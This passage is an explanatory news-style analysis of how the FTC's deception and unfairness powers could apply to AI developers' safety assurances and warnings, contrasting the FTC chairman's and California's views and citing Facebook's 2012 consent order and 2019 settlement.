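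The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something important. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. The FTC's request for marketing material suggests that it is comparing what the companies told customers with what they knew, which would make assurances of safety the obvious target.

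The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also suspicious of warnings. He has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would protect the leaders from smaller competitors. Bonta, by contrast, treats OpenAI's warnings as evidence that it understood a real danger. A developer that told the FTC it had believed its own warnings would therefore help California prove that it knew of the danger. If it said instead that it had exaggerated, investors and customers might claim that they had been misled.

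The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek an order, typically lasting 20 years, and ask for large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating the order. An AI developer under a similar order would risk much larger penalties each time it wrongly said a model was safe.
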